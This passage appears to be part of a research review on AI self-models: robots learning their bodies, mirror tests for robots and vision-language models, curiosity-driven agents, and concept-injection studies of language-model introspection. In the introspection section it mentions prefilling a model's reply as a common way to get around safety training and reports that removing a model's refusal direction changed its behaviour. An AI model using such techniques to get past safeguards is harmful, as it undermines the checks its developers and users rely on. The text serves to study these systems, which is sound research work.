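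When the robot appeared beside a human, the network could have told them apart just by learning what a robot looks like. The test with an identical robot rules that out, but it was more artificial. The human images are real, while Chen and colleagues made the two-robot images by randomly pairing outlines from separate simulated recordings. The robots therefore never shared a scene, blocked the view of each other or copied each other's movements. The method also judges each moment separately, from posture alone, so it could not tell apart two robots in the same pose. A robot that compared movements over several seconds might do better, unless the other one was imitating it.

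The chosen outlines then serve as training data for a three-dimensional body model. For any joint angles and any point in space, it estimates how solid the body is at that point. To compare this with a flat outline, the program follows a line of sight from the camera through each pixel and adds up what it meets:

M̂ = Σₖ Tₖ αₖ vₖ

Here αₖ is now the opacity at the k-th point along the line, Tₖ is the fraction of the view that nearer points have not blocked, and vₖ is a learned estimate of how visible the point is from that direction. Training reduces the squared difference between M̂ and the chosen outline.

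Chen and colleagues then replaced some of the correct outlines with outlines of the other body. They scored the resulting models by overlap, the same measure that Wijmans and colleagues used for the blind agents' floor plans:

| Correct outlines in training | Overlap with the true body |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.902 |
| Chosen by the robot (over 99.5%) | 0.902 |
| 90% | 0.867 |
| 80% | 0.770 |
| 70% | 0.716 |
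| 60% | 0.522 |
| 50% | 0.107 |

A few wrong outlines added a faint image of the other body to the model, and with many, the model no longer separated the two bodies. The scoring probably accounts for part of the final collapse. Training on squared error pushes each prediction towards an average, so when half the outlines are wrong, the predicted value for a pixel on the robot's body falls to about 0.5, which is also the threshold for counting the pixel as occupied. The trend in the other rows still shows that the quality of the body model depends on the robot first identifying the right body.

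Chen and Tan's comparison showed that a good outline does not guarantee accurate movement, so the physical tests matter. In the first test, the robot used a model of its left hand to reach for a small lamp on a table. It succeeded in 44 of 50 trials, bringing the centre of the hand within the required 100 mm, close enough to switch on the lamp. The mean closest distance was 51.3 mm, which is too coarse for fine tasks such as threading a needle. When the robot had to pass its arm through a round hole 200 mm across, it reached the lamp in 10 of 14 settings. In a third test, it copied a person's whole-body poses, but only with an external support holding it up, because its model contains no information about weight or balance.

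In Chen and colleagues' study, a robot learned without labels which of two outlines was its own and what shape its body has. The researchers supplied the program that finds the outlines, the calibrated camera, the guarantee that one of the two outlines was the robot's, and a network that groups the joints into torso, arms and legs. They also set the training objectives, which were to match joints with outlines and then to model the body. Their conclusion that a robot's representation of its body can "emerge" from sensory and motor experience alone therefore overstates the result.

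### When the body could be anything

The same question becomes harder if the body might not be a single connected thing. In Sun, Tian and colleagues (2025), *Body Discovery of Embodied AI*, a program receives a list of objects and some control signals, and has to discover which objects it controls. It sends signals at random and, for each signal q and each object, calculates

effect = average change after q − average change after no signal

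It then repeatedly shuffles the record of when it sent q and when it sent nothing, recalculating the effect each time. If the real effect is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the robot counts the object as part of its body.

Testing many objects produces false alarms. For a simulated robot arm, a 5% threshold found 98% of the true body parts, but only 26% of the objects it picked out belonged to the body. A stricter threshold, adjusted for the number of tests, raised that share to 65% and still found 97% of the parts. As with MARTI-5, the designers hand-coded the test for selfhood, and the robot learned from experience only which objects passed it.

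Here too, the body is whatever the program can control, and some of the test bodies are swarms of drones or sets of lamps.

### What a mirror test measures

In the classic mirror test, an experimenter secretly puts a coloured mark on an animal's face. The animal passes if it uses its reflection to find the mark on its own body. Chimpanzees have passed. According to a more recent report, so has the cleaner wrasse, a small fish. Researchers disagree about whether passing requires self-awareness or only the ability to match the movements an animal feels with the ones it sees.

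Robots show that matching can be enough for part of the test. Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, put a humanoid robot in front of a mirror, another robot and a person. It waved its arm and learned to predict where in the camera image the moving hand would appear. It ignored appearance and judged only whether its own actions had produced the movement it saw. For a single measurement, each observation adds evidence of

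−e²/2σ² + constant

where e is the prediction error and σ is its expected size. An error of one σ costs 0.5 units of evidence, while an error of four σ costs 8, so a few surprising movements are enough to reject a body. A second term comes from a classifier that the researchers had already trained to recognise the visual effects of the robot's arm movements. Lanillos and colleagues themselves argue that an agent can partly pass the mirror test without being conscious of itself.

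Butz and colleagues describe a robot that also touches a mark on its face after seeing it in a mirror. The robot had learned what its face looks like and how to reach for it. A sticker on the face causes a large prediction error at that spot, which triggers the learned reach. The designers built the whole process that links the mirror image to the touch, so passing the test shows that this process works but doesn't indicate whether the robot would recognise itself in any other way.

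A system that finds its body by matching signals can also make humanlike mistakes. In the rubber hand illusion, people see someone stroke a fake hand while feeling strokes on their own hidden hand, and they start to misjudge where their own hand is. Butz and colleagues report that a robot's estimate of its hand position shifted towards a fake hand under similar conditions. The robot combined conflicting signals, weighting each by its estimated reliability.

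In 2026, researchers gave mirror tests to vision-language models, general-purpose models that process both images and text. Nobody had designed these models around a robot body. Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR on the Wall*, placed each model in control of a simulated body whose colour it could see only in an unlabelled mirror. It had to go to the cube of the same colour. The controls are more informative than the basic test. They removed the mirror, added a false statement about the body's colour, or put other agents in the room:

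| Model | Mirror | No mirror | Mirror and false statement | Mirror and other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 52% | 14% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71% | 14% | 43% | 67% |
| GPT 5.1 | 52% | 19% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 38% | 38% | 71% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks best on the basic test, but it also chose the right cube in about half the runs without a mirror, when it could not see its own colour. It must have guessed well or used a clue the researchers had missed. The mirror added 38 percentage points to its score and 57 to Qwen's, so Qwen's lower score is arguably better evidence that a model was using its reflection. Most of these figures have errors of around 10 points, so small differences mean little, and Gemini's higher score in a room full of other agents may be chance.

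The models' statements about themselves were even less reliable. Without a mirror, Claude named a colour for its body in every run. When there was a mirror, in 62% of runs it still named a colour before the mirror came into view.

The runs with the false statement are harder to interpret. Claude looked in the mirror in every one of them and usually still chose the wrong cube. It may have failed to connect the reflection with itself, or it may have connected them and trusted the text more. Text is normally a good source of information for an agent about its own body, so trusting it isn't necessarily a failure of self-recognition.

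Choosing a cube by colour also requires no knowledge of how the body is arranged in space. *MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this knowledge by asking models to move a hand to a mark on their simulated body, which they could see only in a mirror. People succeeded every time. The best of 18 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded in 17% of trials overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 50% when it was told there was a mirror and given step-by-step instructions for reasoning about it. When the instructions did not mention the mirror, success rates fell to about zero. Many models did worse than random movement because they kept moving the hand towards the reflection.

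Both studies used models that have since been surpassed, so the scores may be out of date. The controls would still be useful for newer models, because a stronger model could pass by using more of the many descriptions of mirrors in its pretraining data. The instructions in the colour task also imply that the agent has a body with a colour to find. If a model passed with the mirror but failed without it, that would show that it can apply information about mirrors to itself. Researchers could also test for a learned body model by changing how the simulated arm responds to commands, without mentioning the change in the instructions, and checking whether the model can infer the change from its reflection and still reach the mark.

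## Curiosity and an agent's model of what it does not know

Many of the robots that learned about their own bodies did so by moving at random. This works for a body, which the robot can always observe, but it is a slow way to learn about anything the robot rarely encounters. In one simulated playroom, an agent acting at random interacted with an object in only 0.4% of its steps, so it had little chance to form a concept of objects.

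An agent can collect better experience if it earns reward for going where it has something to learn. Researchers call this curiosity, or intrinsic motivation, because the agent generates the reward itself. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total reward as

r = r_external + β r_intrinsic

where β sets how much the intrinsic part counts. In some of the experiments below, there is no external reward for completing a task, and curiosity determines almost everything the agent sees. It therefore also affects which concepts the agent can form.

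### Rewarding surprise or rewarding progress

The two classic rules both go back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. Each needs a world model f that predicts the next observation s′ from the current observation s and the action a. In slightly simplified notation from Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, the prediction error of the model at time t is

e(fₜ) = ‖fₜ(s, a) − s′‖

Under the first rule, the agent's reward is this error:

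r = e(fₜ)

Under the second rule, its reward is learning progress, the amount by which the error falls when the model learns from the observation:

r = e(fₜ) − e(fₜ₊₁)

The rules lead to very different behaviour when something is impossible to predict. Suppose the robot in the twenty-five rooms finds a lamp in one room and a screen in another, each with a brightness between 0 and 100. Pressing a switch always sets the lamp to 80, while the screen shows 0 or 100 at random. After each observation, the model's prediction moves halfway towards the observed brightness.

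For the lamp, the model starts by predicting 0, so its error is 80, then 40, then 20. For the screen, its average error is 50 whatever it predicts. A prediction of 30, for example, is wrong by 30 half the time and by 70 the other half. The average rewards are:

| Visit | Lamp, prediction error | Lamp, learning progress | Screen, prediction error | Screen, learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
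| 1 | 80 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 50 | 0 |

An agent that follows the first rule should leave the lamp after one visit and watch the screen forever, which is known as the noisy-television problem. A thousand visits to the screen earn it about 50,000 points, compared with 160 for the lamp. Under the second rule, the screen is worth nothing, and the lamp is worth visiting until the agent has learned it.

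The zeros in the last column depend on measuring progress with new frames from the screen. The formula above instead measures error on the same frame before and after the update. If the model predicts 50 and the screen shows 100, the update moves the prediction to 75, and the error on that frame falls from 50 to 25. The agent earns 25 points although it has learned nothing that will help it predict the next frame. A model that learns more slowly would earn less, but still more than zero.

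Recent methods avoid this by training a second network to estimate errors. Hou and colleagues' network estimates how wrong the previous version of the world model would have been on a new observation, and the agent's reward is that estimate minus the current model's error. Bhaskara and Wang's network estimates the error that will remain once the world model has finished learning, and they subtract this from the current error. For the screen, both differences should average about zero.

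The problem also occurs in practice. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), researchers put a noisy television in a maze, and agents rewarded for prediction error took much longer to learn to reach the goal, though some got there consistently in long runs. One remedy is to measure error only on features the agent can affect, so that it ignores a screen it can't control. But as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts, this fails if the agent has a remote control, because then its own actions produce the noise.

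What counts as noise also depends on the learner. If a screen follows a rule too complex for the agent's network, the agent can predict it no better than a random screen. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, makes the same point about people, who could hardly have been curious about differential topology a thousand years ago.

### An agent that looks for its own errors

*Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that follows the first rule. The agent is in a simulated room ten metres square with one or two objects, drawn from sixteen shapes such as cones and cylinders. It can move forwards and backwards, turn, and push or twist any object in view and within two metres. It sees through a camera and receives no external reward.

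The agent has three parts:

- The world model learns what actions do. In the main version, it receives images from before and after an action and works out which action the agent took. Another version predicts the next image in a compressed form.
- The self-model, a separate network, receives the last two images and a possible action. It predicts how large the world model's errors will be over the next T steps.
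- The policy draws 1,000 random actions, asks the self-model to score each one, and favours those with the largest predicted errors.

The probability of choosing action a is proportional to

exp(β Σᵢ E[Lᵢ | a])

where Lᵢ is the world model's error i steps ahead, E is the self-model's expectation, and β sets how strongly the agent prefers larger errors. As the agent keeps choosing situations that its world model handles badly, the world model gets practice on exactly those situations.

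The agent's behaviour went through four stages:

1. At first it mostly moved around, and the world model's error fell as it learned the effects of the agent's own movement.
2. The error then rose, because the agent had started to interact with objects, which are harder to predict. Interactions grew to about 60% of its steps.
3. It learned to turn and look for an object, approach it, and keep it in view. The self-model predicted larger errors for actions that brought an object closer.
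4. With two objects in the room, the error rose again as the agent brought them together and played with both at once.

The last stage appeared only in the main version, and only when the self-model predicted far enough ahead (with T = 40 but not T = 5). When Haber and colleagues halved the room's dimensions and the agent's speed in the one-object experiment, the stages came in the same order but about four times as fast.

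Haber and colleagues describe the third stage as navigation and planning, but it does not meet the definition of planning used for the Sokoban agent, which revised a route before taking it. The self-model scores one action at a time and never produces a sequence of actions. Its output is more like a critic's, except that it predicts error instead of reward.

### Comparisons and transfer

To find out what curiosity added, the researchers trained other agents that acted at random, or whose world model had a vision network with frozen random weights. They then fitted simple readouts to each agent's activations to see whether it could locate an object in the image and tell the sixteen shapes apart, neither of which it had been trained to do. *Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated Self-Aware Agents* (2018), the preprint of the study, gives these results for agents trained with one object:

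| Actions | World model | Steps with object play | Forces inferred correctly | Location error (pixels) | Shapes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Frozen vision | 0.5% | 20.8% | 15.0 | 13.0% |
| Random | Learned vision | 0.4% | 42.1% | 5.9 | 12.3% |
| Curious | Frozen vision | 47.9% | 33.1% | 10.1 | 22.0% |
| Curious | Learned vision | 61.1% | 51.1% | 4.4 | 28.5% |
| Curious | Predicts next image | 12.8% | 45.1% | 5.9 | 18.7% |

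Guessing would be right for 6.25% of shapes. The full curious agent recognised more than four times as many, and training with two objects raised its score to 39.7%, compared with 16.1% for an agent that acted at random. The information about shape is a by-product, and the researchers did not test whether the agent used it.

The agent in the third row of the table had a world model whose vision network could not learn, yet it still played with objects nearly half the time and recognised shapes better than the agent with learned vision and random actions. The readouts could draw on the self-model's activations as well as the world model's. The most likely explanation is that the self-model learned something about shapes while learning which situations cause errors.

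### How much the designers supplied

The order of the stages depends largely on the setup. When no object is within reach, the world model infers only two numbers, one for moving and one for turning. When one object is within reach, it must also infer three forces and three torques. Any learner would find its own movement easier to learn, so an agent that seeks out its world model's errors should turn to the objects once it has mastered movement.

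The researchers also made a less visible choice when they divided the errors into bands. The self-model predicts which band an error will fall into, not its exact size. The one-object experiments used two bands, and the researchers tuned the boundary between them for "object attention", according to the preprint's supplement. The boundary lay above nearly all the errors from the agent's own movement and below nearly all those from playing with an object. In effect, the researchers chose which errors counted as interesting in order to direct the agent's attention towards objects. The agent still had to discover from images that objects produced errors above the boundary, and how to reach them.

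The agent also faced its own version of the noisy-television problem. If it presses an object straight into the floor, the object doesn't move however hard it presses, so the world model can't infer the force from the images. The model's error never goes away, so an agent that seeks errors has a reason to keep pressing. Some of the play may have been useless in this way, although the gain in inferring forces shows that much of it was not. Haber and colleagues later listed curiosity about what is "novel but learnable" among their next steps.

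### Is the error predictor a self-model?

This is the one of the six kinds of self-model that is about the agent's own knowledge. It meets the use condition by design, since the policy relies on it alone. It should also meet the tracking condition, because training keeps adjusting it to the world model's latest errors.

Distinction is harder to establish. A network that gives every cone a high score might represent a fact about cones, which roll in complicated ways, rather than a fact about the agent. As the agent learns, its errors on cones fall while the cones stay the same, so a predictor that tracks the agent's knowledge should lower its score. A direct test would give an experienced agent a beginner's error predictor. If the predictor represents what the agent knows, the experienced agent should go back to things it has already learned.

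Even if it passed, this would be a self-model only in a narrow sense, because it holds one kind of fact about one part of the agent and nothing about the agent's body, location or plans. *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2018), a companion paper by the same researchers, calls it a "loss model", loss being the usual term for training error. The researchers also built it in as a separate network with its own training objective, so only its contents are learned. By contrast, nobody programmed the agent to approach objects or play with two of them, or directly rewarded it for doing so.

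An agent that follows learning progress has to compare its present errors with its past ones. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) classifies this monitoring as metacognition, or knowledge about one's own knowledge. It describes a lower loop that acts and updates the world model, and an upper loop that tracks progress and chooses what to do next. In such designs, the researchers supply the upper loop.

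### Agents that came to prefer their groupmates

Curiosity can also produce behaviour that looks incurious. In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) raised ten agents with birdlike bodies in a simulated room. Each agent received a reward for its world model's prediction errors and a small penalty for moving. After training, they switched learning off and measured how closely the agents gathered. Their index divides the average distance to the nearest neighbour by the distance expected if the agents were scattered at random, so 1 means no grouping and 0 means a tight cluster.

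In a realistic outdoor scene, agents raised together scored 0.40, while agents raised alone scored 1.19 when the researchers put them together. With the curiosity reward at a tenth of its usual strength, agents raised together did not group. In a separate test, an agent grew up with a single moving object and later spent more time near it than near one of a different colour or shape. This resembles imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick becomes attached to something it sees early in life.

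The reward for surprise created a preference for the familiar because the other agents were the least predictable things in the room during training, and approaching them brought high reward. Once learning stopped, the agents kept this habit without the reward, much as the CoinRun agent kept running right after its coin had moved. Lee and colleagues point out that if learning had continued, the agents would have kept seeking unpredictable experiences.

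The result may therefore be a useful form of the noisy-television problem. The object the agent imprinted on moved at random. An agent rewarded for learning progress would probably lose interest in it sooner and might not imprint on it.

### Curiosity and the meaning of commands

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, tested whether curiosity helps a robot learn what words mean. Their simulated robot has two wheels, an arm, a small camera and touch sensors. It hears commands made of a verb, a colour and a shape, such as "push left green pole". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 commands. The researchers trained the robot on 60 of them and tested it on the other 120.

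The robot earned reward for carrying out the command, for varied movement and, in some versions, for curiosity. Tinker and colleagues measured curiosity in a third way, as the information gained from an observation:

D_KL[q(z | o, h) ‖ p(z | h)]

Here p is the robot's estimate of the hidden situation z before the latest observation o, given its memory h, and q is its estimate afterwards. The quantity is zero if the observation does not change the estimate and grows with the size of the change.

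After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with full curiosity carried out 85.1% of the commands they had not been trained on, compared with 41% for robots with no curiosity. When the researchers doubled the training to 120,000 rounds, robots without curiosity reached 80.8%, so curiosity sped up learning but was not necessary for it. Vocabulary size also mattered. When there were only 48 possible commands, and training again covered a third of them, even curious robots carried out just 29% of the new ones.

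Part of the benefit came from a tutor's voice, which named what the robot had done whenever it achieved any goal on the list, even the wrong one. Robots with full curiosity were also curious about this voice, so they earned reward for actions that produced informative feedback. Robots that were curious only about sight, touch and their own joints did less well.

The robots succeeded first on the commands they had trained on and only later on new combinations. Halfway through training, their internal codes for the verbs were arranged somewhat differently for each colour, but by the end the arrangement was nearly the same across colours. This is the kind of reusable structure that the transfer condition for concepts requires, although the new commands contained only familiar words.

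### Do language-model agents play?

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, a body on a simulated island but no task. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Thirteen agents spent thirty hours there. Every hour the researchers reset the island and the conversation, and the agents kept only what they had written in their files.

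The agents built towers, laid out pictures on the ground, bowled with the rock, and tested how far objects fly when thrown during a jump. Cloos and colleagues found four signs that theorists use to identify play in people and animals: rules the player invents, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals pursued for their own sake. One agent counted fifty catches in a juggling game, realised that it had picked the cube up again before the cube could fly, cancelled its record and started again.

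The setup encouraged this activity. Each agent had a file that described it as naturally curious and easily bored, and whenever it stopped, it received an automatic message asking it to continue doing whatever it wanted. The researchers also ran five agents with a shorter prompt and no file, but those agents still used a model pretrained on a great deal of human writing about games. Unlike the earlier agents, none of the island agents received a reward for surprise or progress. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) reviews the research tradition and finds broad agreement that curiosity requires a predictive model whose errors or improvement drive exploration. The island agents did make predictions and test them, but nothing in the setup measured their progress.

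The thirteen agents did learn from the experience, and generally beat newcomers on four tasks they had not been told about. They placed an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, for example, compared with 3.5 for newcomers. Their network weights had not changed, so the knowledge had to be in their notes, and the researchers tested this by removing some of the notes. One agent had discovered that throwing the rock hard produces extra cubes. Without its notes on this technique, it built two towers on average instead of six, and its other scores did not change. Another agent had learned to throw during a jump, which the designers had not known was possible. Without its notes on this, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the peak. These results show that thirty hours of experience helped the agents, but not that play in particular did. Testing that would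 require a comparison with agents that had spent the same time on assigned tasks.

The notes also show that an agent can be wrong about what it knows. Although the agents were told to separate what they had verified from what they suspected, one wrongly recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them. It built taller towers after the researchers erased that note. Such a belief tends to persist, because an agent that has given up on placing blocks never gets the evidence that would correct it. Haber and colleagues' error predictor has the same weakness, since the agent will tend to avoid anything for which it wrongly predicts a small error.

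### How far the comparison with infants holds

Haber and colleagues compare their agent's stages to those of infants, who also learn to control their own movement, attend to objects and then combine them. Psychologists disagree about whether infants have built-in systems for tracking objects and understanding simple physics, or could develop these abilities through curiosity. Curiosity led the agent through a similar order without a built-in concept of an object. This doesn't show that infants develop the same way, because the order follows so closely from what is hard to predict in the room that many kinds of learner might go through it.

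Human curiosity may also differ in its details from that of Haber and colleagues' agent. Hou and colleagues cite evidence that people monitor their learning progress as they explore, whereas the agent sought out prediction errors.

Tinker and colleagues report another parallel with children. When they swapped the meanings of two commands, nine of ten robots first got the exceptions right, then got them wrong as they learned the general rule, and finally recovered. Children learning irregular verbs similarly say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. But as the researchers note, neural networks showed this pattern decades ago when learning the English past tense, so it is not a sign of curiosity in particular. The researchers also expected simple actions to come before complex ones, which was only partly right. Pushing sideways came late, but the other four actions developed at about the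 same speed.

Despite these similarities, the agents learned from very different experience than infants do. Haber and colleagues' agent had no arms or sense of touch and gathered its data in sixteen rooms at once. Tinker and colleagues' robot needed about 60,000 trials to learn seventeen words and phrases, and it heard complete commands from the first trial. An infant spends at least six months moving, touching and dealing with people before it understands much language, and it starts with single words.

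Newly hatched chicks may offer a fairer comparison, because researchers can control nearly everything a chick sees. Lee and colleagues suggest raising chicks and agents in matching environments, so that differences in experience would be less likely to explain any differences in the preferences they develop.

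## What language models know about their own internal states

Haber and colleagues' curious agent predicted its own errors, but it had no way to talk about them. A language model can describe itself fluently, which makes evidence of self-knowledge harder to judge. Because its training text includes many people describing their own thoughts, it can produce "I notice something odd" whether or not anything odd is happening inside it, so the sentence alone is not evidence of introspection.

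Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four requirements for an introspective report:

1. The report is accurate.
2. The state it describes caused it, so a different state would have led to a different report.
3. That influence stayed inside the network and did not pass through text the model had already produced.
4. The model registered the state as a state of its own before putting it into words.

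A model that outputs "I am a transformer" is accurate but fails the second requirement if it only learned the sentence in training. If someone steers a model towards the sea and it notices only after writing three paragraphs about waves, it fails the third. The fourth is harder to test. If someone boosts "love" in the activations and asks what the model is thinking about, it may begin with "I am thinking about" because that is a common way to answer, then produce "love" because that is now the most likely next word. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence on this requirement, and much of the later dispute is about it.

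The requirements exclude much of what people call self-knowledge. A model can know which company made it, recognise which character it is playing, or predict how it would answer a question, all without access to its current activations. Introspection belongs to one of the six kinds of self-model, the kind about internal states.

### Concept injection

To check a report about an internal state, a researcher has to know what the state is. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, solved this by creating the state:

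1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer just before it answers. Subtract the average for many other words. The remainder, v, represents "bread".
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind. Then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. While the model processes the question and answers it, add αv to its activations at that layer. On control trials, add nothing.
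4. Have another language model grade the answer. To succeed, the answer must be coherent, report an injected thought, and name the concept, and the report must come before the concept's name.

The yes-or-no question matters because steering towards "bread" makes the word "bread" more probable, but has no obvious connection to "yes".

Lindsey tested nine Claude models. The two most capable, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the layer and strength that worked best. That layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine models reported a thought in 100 control trials. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, while very strong ones dominated the answer. For example, a strong injection of "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

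Injecting the same concepts did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer is "no". The model might also have said "yes" only because that answer let it mention bread. To test this, Lindsey invited it to name any concept if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. It did much worse without the explanation in step 2. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

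Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, and the later studies used open-weight models that are also well behind today's best models, which may do much better or fail in different ways.

### Words the model did not choose

Injection is artificial, so Lindsey also looked for a case in which introspection would be useful. Users can write the beginning of a model's reply, a trick called prefilling that people often use to get around safety training. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident.

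Lindsey then repeated the test with "bread" injected into the activations from before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 now called the answer an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting a different word had a weaker effect, and injecting "bread" after the prefilled word had no such effect. The model therefore seems to compare its output with a record of what it was about to produce. Wu and Xiao's agents apparently made a similar comparison when they re-sent garbled messages, but Lindsey tested for it by altering the stored intention, which nobody had done in those agents.

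Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found the same kind of comparison in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to pick a food and discuss it, then to report whether its answer had been prefilled, meaning that someone else had written the beginning. After the model had answered freely, they replaced its stored activations for the question with those for a question about haggis. In each of eight subject areas, a swap of this kind could make the model wrongly report a prefill. When they had in fact begun the answer with "Haggis is", the same swap made the model stop reporting the prefill.

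Two of Lindsey's other experiments are weaker evidence of introspection. In one, all nine models could often name a concept injected while they processed a sentence and still copy the sentence correctly, so they had not mistaken the injection for text. In the other, while copying an unrelated sentence, the models represented "aquariums" more strongly when told to think about aquariums than when told not to. Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not require introspection.

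### Detecting that something is wrong, but not what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. The percentages leave out garbled and off-topic answers:

| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
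| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong guesses | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When the models guessed wrong, they named common, concrete, pleasant things. Partial access to the injected concept should have produced closer guesses, such as "cake" for "bread". Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's answer, while right ones came later, after about 43 words at one layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the answer began, Qwen detected the injection about as often but mentioned the concept much less, especially for injections at later layers. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, and that continuing the injection sometimes pushes the guess towards the right word.

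Their controls also tested whether the reports were about the model itself. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to answer "yes" when they asked whether a different model had received an injection as when they asked about Qwen. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. At the better layers, it still answered "yes" more often to the question about itself, so some effect remains, but it is smaller than the raw detection rate. At the other layers, the reports fail the distinction condition for a self-model because they do not distinguish Qwen from another system.

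### A default "no" that injections switch off

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar, Yang and colleagues including Lindsey, traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. It uses transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and break a layer's computation into many features. Two groups of features matter for detection. "Gate" features are active when there is no injection and push the model towards answering "no" when asked if it detects one. "Evidence carriers", in earlier layers, respond to injections in many different directions and suppress the gates. The model has hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each with a small effect.

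The gates meet the intervention condition. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injection trials into trials with no injection, Gemma reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

The team also tested whether some concepts merely point in a direction that favours "yes". If so, pushing the activations one way might produce a "yes", but pushing them the opposite way should not. For pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, adding the difference between the two and subtracting it both triggered detection in 23.3% of cases, which a simple bias towards "yes" can't explain.

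### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model can also answer "no" while its activations indicate "yes". In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, but only while it processed an opening exchange with fixed wording. They then removed the injection and asked the model whether a concept had been injected, so it had to rely on stored activations. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so anyone reading only the answers would conclude that the model had completely failed to detect the injections.

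The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities as if they came from the last layer. The signal appeared at around layer 48 of 64, peaked near layer 60, and shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. When the researchers added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the final probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

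Part of this may be because injections push uncertain answers toward "yes" in general. They hardly changed the answers to easy factual questions, but they raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The prompt's effect also varied by model. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

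Macar and colleagues' results suggest that the signal may fade because models trained to refuse some requests also learn to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusal, the model's detection rate at a low injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

### Is an anomaly detector enough?

Lederman and Mahowald still count what they found as introspection. They compare it to Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 theory that people often make up explanations for their own mental processes. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues questioned whether the models really lack access to the content of the injected concept. After switching off the injection, they asked Qwen to pick the concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. Under the best of 24 prompts, its late layers gave the correct answer 99.9% of the time for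 "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that such results show only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a correct "yes" in Lindsey's experiment cannot show whether the model detected that someone had changed its activations or only that its state was unusual, because both are true on exactly the same trials. The researchers added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered a separate answer for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

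The first result is not very damaging, because a prompt that plants an obsession does, in a loose sense, inject a thought. The second is more serious because the model had a suitable answer available. But Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they acknowledge that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where those states came from.

Their deeper point concerns Lindsey's fourth requirement, that the model represent its own state as such. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size would give an accurate report caused by the alteration, but it would not have such a representation. Gemma's circuit is more elaborate because it responds to many directions and depends on context, but it could still work in the same way, with an unusual pattern switching off a "no". The evidence for the first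 three requirements is fairly good, at least for reports that something is unusual. To establish the fourth, researchers would need to find a representation that means "this state of mine is unusual" and show that the model uses it for more than one answer.

Singh and colleagues also examined experiments in which a model learns from examples to predict labels that researchers computed from the model's own activations. A simple probe on the input words did at least as well as the model, so the task required no access to internal states. This comparison applies the raw-input control for probes to introspection. Concept injection experiments satisfy the control by design, because the input text is the same with and without the injection.

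### Training a model to detect injections

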